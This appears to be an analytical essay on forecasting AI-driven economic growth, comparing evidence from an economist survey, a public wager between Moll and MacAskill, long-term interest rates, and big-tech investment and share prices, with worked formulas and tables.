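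In February 2026 they graded the story's predictions for 2025. On average, the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. For example, in the story AI solves 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best published score in early August was about 75 percent. Few forecasters make claims this specific and then publish their own errors. The predictions were also much more accurate than a forecast of stalled AI progress would have been.

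At the same pace, counted from the start of 2025, the story's superhuman programmer would arrive in about the middle of 2028 instead of March 2027, and its superhuman AI in the middle of 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. This assumes the whole story runs more slowly but is otherwise unchanged. One year of data cannot confirm that assumption, because most of the predicted acceleration comes after 2025.

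A simplified example shows how little the first year reveals. Suppose AI progress in the story follows a curve that reaches infinity after three years. At 65 percent of the pace, the curve would take 4.6 years to reach infinity. The table compares this slower curve with steady exponential growth that matches it after one year.

| Years after the start | Same loop at 65% of the pace | Steady growth, no acceleration |
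|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.7 |

Both would receive the same grade after one year, although only the first contains a self-reinforcing loop. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast by October 2026 is better evidence about the story's mechanism. That figure falls between the story's 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027, although METR measured overall progress on well-defined tasks, not just algorithmic progress. An estimate near 4 in spring 2027 would support the original timetable, while one still near 2 would suggest that the loop was weaker than in the story, not just late.

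The grade is even weaker evidence about the economy. The story's closest figure to an economic result for 2025 is the leading AI company's revenue, and one company can grow very quickly by drawing spending away from others. The large economic changes come later in the story, when superhuman AI directs the construction of robot factories, much as American car plants switched to making bombers in the Second World War. This assumes that AI becomes superhuman and that companies can then obtain land, power, materials and permits almost as fast as the AI can design the factories. Those assumptions would remain untested even if every predicted benchmark score for 2025 had been exactly right.

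## What surveys, wagers and asset prices imply

Most scenarios for AI and growth come without probabilities, so people who want them often look at what others believe. Economists state their beliefs in surveys, a few people have bet on theirs, and investors reveal something about theirs through bond and share prices. None of this evidence measures the feedback loop itself, and the three kinds differ in whose beliefs they reflect and what those people lose if they are wrong.

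### What forecasters expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in the industry and 25 in policy research. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

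Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

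The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent. Every group considered it the least likely of the three.

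The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual growth in US GDP.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

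The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are around 2 percent. But no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even assuming rapid AI progress.

This is surprising, because the rapid scenario is close to full automation, for which Trammell and Korinek's model can give growth of 20 percent or more. Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Slow adoption explains the forecast for 2025–2029 well, since the machines in the rapid scenario would barely have arrived, but it explains the one for 2045–2049 less well, because firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt them. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and, in the rapid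 scenario, social unrest.

Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities for 2045–2049, which gave a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent in the rapid scenario. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10 percent.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what better AI would do to the economy. But Karger and colleagues split the variation in long-run forecasts into these two parts and found that beliefs about economic effects accounted for most of it.

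The economists' forecasts for 2045–2049 show how this can happen. If growth is 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario and 2.5 percent overall, it must average about 2.3 percent across the other two scenarios. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario less than a 7 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 20 percent. At these growth rates, raising that chance from 7 to 20 percent increases the overall forecast by only about 0.15 percentage points.

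Suppose two economists both give the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, but one expects 2 percent growth in that case and the other 8 percent. Their overall forecasts then differ by 0.14 × 6, or 0.84 percentage points. Disagreement about economic effects therefore matters more here than disagreement about AI itself, though economists also disagree widely about AI.

The scenarios stop in 2030, but the forecasts continue to 2049. Two economists might agree on what AI can do in 2030 but disagree on whether it will then improve itself. The calculation counts this as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is about the AI research loop. The result is therefore more convincing for the forecasts that end in 2029.

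Survey forecasts of AI progress have been unstable. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites two surveys of AI researchers, published in 2018 and 2022, in which the median date for AI to outperform people at every task was around 2060. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that a later survey of 2,778 researchers had a median of 2047. It also reports that the median date for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2060 to 2028 in four years.

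Forecasters who use the available evidence well should move their dates later about as often as earlier. These large moves in one direction suggest, but don't prove, that earlier panels underestimated AI progress. A single surprise could have caused most of the change, and none of the revised dates has arrived yet.

The economists in the new survey may be making the same mistake, but correcting it would barely change their growth forecast. If the rapid scenario had a 50 percent chance instead of 14 percent, their figures would imply overall growth of about 2.9 percent in 2045–2049. Their growth forecast can be badly wrong only if they are also wrong about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

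The respondents may not represent their professions either. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 3 percent completed the survey. People who spend eight hours on such questions are probably more interested in AI than most economists are. Weighting the economists by experience and continent made little difference, but it could not correct for this greater interest in AI. Respondents could win prizes for the quality of their reasoning, but they lost nothing if their forecasts were wrong.

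### The wager between Moll and MacAskill

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records three bets, all at four-to-one odds.

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
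| Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

If *p* is the probability of fast growth, the optimists break even on average when

*p* × $240,000 = (1 − *p*) × $60,000, so *p* = 60,000 / 300,000 = 20%

If both sides care only about their average winnings, the optimists must think the chance is above 20 percent and the sceptics must think it is below, but either side's estimate could be near 20 percent or far from it. MacAskill might believe 25 percent or 70 percent, and Moll might believe 15 percent or 0.1 percent. The break-even chance of 20 percent is within the 4 to 25 percent that Laplace's rule gives for this event, depending on the historical record used.

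Even these limits depend on how useful the money would be. A dollar matters less to someone who has become rich, and the optimists collect only if the economy booms. Let *m* be the value of a dollar in a boom compared with its value otherwise. The break-even probability is then

60 / (60 + 240*m*)

| Value of a dollar in a boom (*m*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.87 | 22% |
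| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 14% |

If a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, someone whose income rises by 15 percent has an *m* of 0.87, which hardly changes the result. Income would have to double for the break-even probability to reach 33 percent. But an optimist who expects AI to take their job might need the money more in a boom, so they could sensibly accept the bet even if they thought fast growth was only 15 percent likely.

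MacAskill's winnings, however, would go to a charity that Moll chooses from those working on AI safety, extinction risks and similar problems. If such work is more useful before a boom than during one, he needs more than a 20 percent chance of winning to justify the bet on charitable grounds.

The payment schedule slightly favours the optimists. The sceptics must pay as soon as official data show fast growth, while the optimists pay only in early 2034. The stakes rise with consumer prices but earn no interest. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, $240,000 received in early 2030 is worth about $216,000 at the time of the bet, and $60,000 paid in early 2034 is worth about $48,000. This lowers the break-even probability to 18 percent.

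Neither side has put its stake in escrow, so the winner would have to rely on the loser's honesty and ability to pay. If the optimists thought there was a 10 percent chance of not being paid if they won, their break-even probability would rise from 20 to about 22 percent.

A more basic problem is that people bet for reasons other than money. A public bet draws attention to an argument, which may be worth a few thousand dollars. Ho's $200,000 is harder to explain this way, but it makes up five sixths of the sceptics' stakes, so the total mostly reflects one person's confidence. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers both sides sincere. The bet is good evidence that informed people disagree about a clearly defined event, but weak evidence of how likely that event is.

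### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices reflect the beliefs of far more people than surveys or wagers do, with far more money at stake. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argues that investors who expected explosive growth would demand much higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

The reason is that people prefer to spread their spending over time. Suppose someone's consumption will grow by *g* over the next year, and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to consumption. If they save a dollar, they get back 1 + *r* dollars, where *r* is the real interest rate. Each of those dollars is worth only 1 / (1 + *g*) as much to them, because they will be richer. They also value the future a little less than the present, by a rate ρ. They are willing to save one more dollar only if

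(1 + *r*) / [(1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)] is at least 1

For small growth rates this gives *r* ≈ ρ + *g*. With ρ at 1 percent, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Real rates never exceeded 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues studied. If the value people place on an extra dollar falls twice as fast as they get richer, the same growth rates imply interest rates of about 5 and 61 percent.

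Interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to make them richer, but also if they expected it to cause human extinction, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. High rates therefore couldn't show which outcome investors expected, but low rates would be evidence that they expected neither.

In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This supports the theory, but the data contain few independent cases because the periods overlap and the four countries' growth moves together. None of these cases includes anything close to explosive growth.

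The American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors firmly rejected the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. For 2026, Wachter and Wachter use a rate of 2.7 percent. With ρ at 1 percent, the simple formula gives expected growth of 1.7 percent a year, which is no acceleration. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, on the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

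### What a 10 percent chance would do

Investors might think explosive growth is possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth next year and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth. Expected growth is then 4.8 percent, so the simple formula gives an interest rate of 5.8 percent.

This is too high, because the formula treats growth as certain. In the boom, savers get their money back when they need it least, so the ordinary outcome has more influence on what they demand. Averaging the value of the repayment instead of the growth rate gives

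1 + *r* = 1.01 / (0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30) = 1.053

The interest rate is therefore 5.3 percent, compared with 3.0 percent if nobody expected a boom.

The effect on long-term bonds is much smaller. If there is a 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent after five years and stays there, the annual interest rate on a bond that pays everything back after ten years rises only from 3.0 to 3.8 percent. Even an infinitely large boom would raise it only to 4.1 percent, because at worst the repayment becomes worthless to savers in 10 percent of cases, and the extra interest that compensates them is spread over ten years.

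A probability *p* of explosive growth before a bond pays out in *T* years can raise the bond's yield by at most −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*, however quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A probability *p* of extinction before the bond pays out would raise the yield by that maximum amount.

| Chance of a boom or extinction before the bond pays | Largest rise, 10-year bond | Largest rise, 30-year bond |
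|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors put the chance of explosive growth within a decade below 50 percent. They are much weaker evidence that investors put it below 10 percent, especially when the rates are on 30-year bonds.

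The 30-year rate rose from 1.6 to 2.7 percent. Assuming investors initially saw no chance of a boom or extinction within 30 years, the formula implies that they now see at least a 28 percent chance if changing beliefs about AI caused the whole rise, or 8 percent if those beliefs caused a quarter of it. But the same rate rose from below zero to 1.6 percent between March and December 2022, so changes of this size can happen for other reasons.

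### Other explanations for interest rates

Government borrowing is one of those reasons. Lenders may demand more interest if they worry about public debt, which in the United States is about 120 percent of GDP. Faster growth would make that debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in interest rates that an AI boom would otherwise cause. Building data centres can also push rates up, because technology companies compete with other borrowers for savings. That would happen even if the data centres proved a bad investment.

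Investors may also not have thought much about AI. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility and estimate that, if the market is wrong, investors who bet correctly on US government bonds could make at least $1 trillion. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2.7 to 3.7 percent, its price would fall by about 25 percent. Someone who had borrowed such bonds and sold them could then buy them back for that much less. But they would have to cover the cost of the position until other investors changed their minds, which might take a decade. Mistakes about distant events can therefore last longer in market prices than mistakes about next quarter's profits.

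If AI's gains go to a few firms and their owners, the formula may fail altogether. People who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model with different groups of people in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

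Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that people who expected to get rich would want to save less. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting most people. This reply is stronger for 30 percent growth than for 11 percent, and stronger for the distant future than for the years when workers are losing their jobs.

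The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on what the growth produces. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Each extra dollar becomes less valuable if AI produces more of what people already buy, but a rich person may still want every dollar they can get if AI produces a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods of this kind could leave interest rates unchanged despite rapid growth.

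Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) describes a study of how long-term interest rates changed after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, rates fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means the releases made investors expect less growth or less danger, perhaps because they had expected even better models. The releases might also have made investors more uncertain about their own incomes, and unrelated economic news could have moved rates over several weeks.

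High share prices alone don't show that investors expect explosive growth, because faster growth has two opposite effects on share prices. It raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate, *r*, at which investors discount those dividends. If dividends grow forever at rate *g*, a share is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*) times its annual dividend. In the simple example, *r* − *g* is 1 percent whether growth is 2 or 30 percent, so shares cost 100 times their annual dividends in both cases.

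### Inferring a boom from investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

In their model, a company that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so the 2022 spending would maintain a capital stock of 155 / 0.25, or $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor *b*, spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 has to cover the wear on the old stock, the expansion, and three years of wear on the larger stock:

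spending = $620 billion × [0.25 + (*b* − 1) + 0.75*b*]

They put total spending at $2,452 billion, which gives a *b* of about 2.7. They estimated the 2027 figure, $1,090 billion, because the companies had not published plans for that year. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, *b* would be 2.4.

The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output before this boom, so a 2.7-fold gain in its productivity adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Much faster growth requires further booms. Wachter and Wachter infer how likely those are after 2030 from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 index were about 1 percent of share prices. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, made up of the 2.7 percent interest rate and about 5 percent for risk, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. If each boom raises AI productivity by 169 percent, then

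yearly probability of a boom = 7% / 169% ≈ 4%

At that rate, there is a 56 percent chance of at least one more boom within 20 years.

For the 2030 scenarios, Wachter and Wachter assume a different probability, a 50 percent chance of a boom in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose it because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and did not infer it from investment or share prices.

| Further booms in 2029 and 2030 | Assumed probability | Extra GDP from AI |
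|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 58% |

The inferred probability of 4 percent is also sensitive to its assumptions. The calculation assumes that all growth in dividends comes from AI and that the AI sector's expected growth matches that of the whole stock market. If dividends would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, the probability falls to about 3 percent. If investors also require a risk premium of 3 percent instead of 5, it falls to about 2 percent. Companies also buy back their own shares, which raises dividends per share without growth in total profits.

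High share prices could instead mean that investors expect firms to receive a larger share of income. Suppose dividends start at 3 percent of GDP and grow by 7 percent a year while GDP grows by 2 percent. After 20 years, they would be only about 8 percent of GDP. Dividends can therefore grow quickly for decades even if GDP growth does not speed up.

Investment shows what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, which companies built for customers who never came. Even when analysed separately, each of the five companies' investment implies a large expected productivity gain, from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But several of them may be building for the same customers, each hoping to win most of the market. If they cannot all succeed, their combined investment overstates what AI will add to GDP.

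The interest-rate test also looks weaker in this model. A 4 percent yearly chance of a boom raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, even if the AI sector eventually makes up almost the whole economy. It raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about three percentage points. Both figures assume the risk aversion that Wachter and Wachter use for their main result.

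### Comparing the answers

The three kinds of evidence use different outcomes and dates, so their probabilities cannot simply be averaged.

| Evidence | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed economists | Average growth above 4.6% a year in 2025–2029 | 10% |
| Wager | 15% growth per person within a year, by the end of 2033 | 20% (break-even) |
| 30-year interest rate | Lasting explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | At least 8% or 28%, if AI caused a quarter or all of the rise since 2022 |
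| Investment and share prices | Another 2.7-fold gain in AI productivity | 50% a year in 2029–2030 (assumed), then 4% a year (inferred) |

The survey can be compared roughly with the wager. Four years of 2.5 percent growth followed by one of 15 percent would average 4.9 percent. The economists therefore see less than a 10 percent chance of such a jump in 2029, and probably much less, since steady growth of about 5 percent would produce the same average. The wager runs four years longer, but the economists would have to be considerably more optimistic about those years to put the chance at 20 percent.

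Interest rates are a poor test of the wager because only the prospect of a lasting boom would visibly affect them. A 20 percent chance that growth reaches 15 percent for one year and then returns to 2 percent would raise the 30-year rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, one more boom adds about 14 percent to GDP over at least two years, so the optimists would probably need two booms to win. The chance of two booms is 25 percent under the probabilities assumed for 2029 and 2030. If the 4 percent chance implied by share prices applied to each year from 2029 to 2033 instead, the chance of two or more booms would be about 1.5 percent. The apparent agreement with the wager therefore comes from assuming a 50 percent chance, not from market data.

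The forecasts for 2050 are closer together. If there are no further booms in 2029 and 2030, Wachter and Wachter expect AI to add 30 percent to GDP by 2050, or about one percentage point a year. The economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth in 2045–2049 by the same amount. This agreement only modestly supports either forecast, because economists and investors follow the same news about AI and may make the same mistakes.
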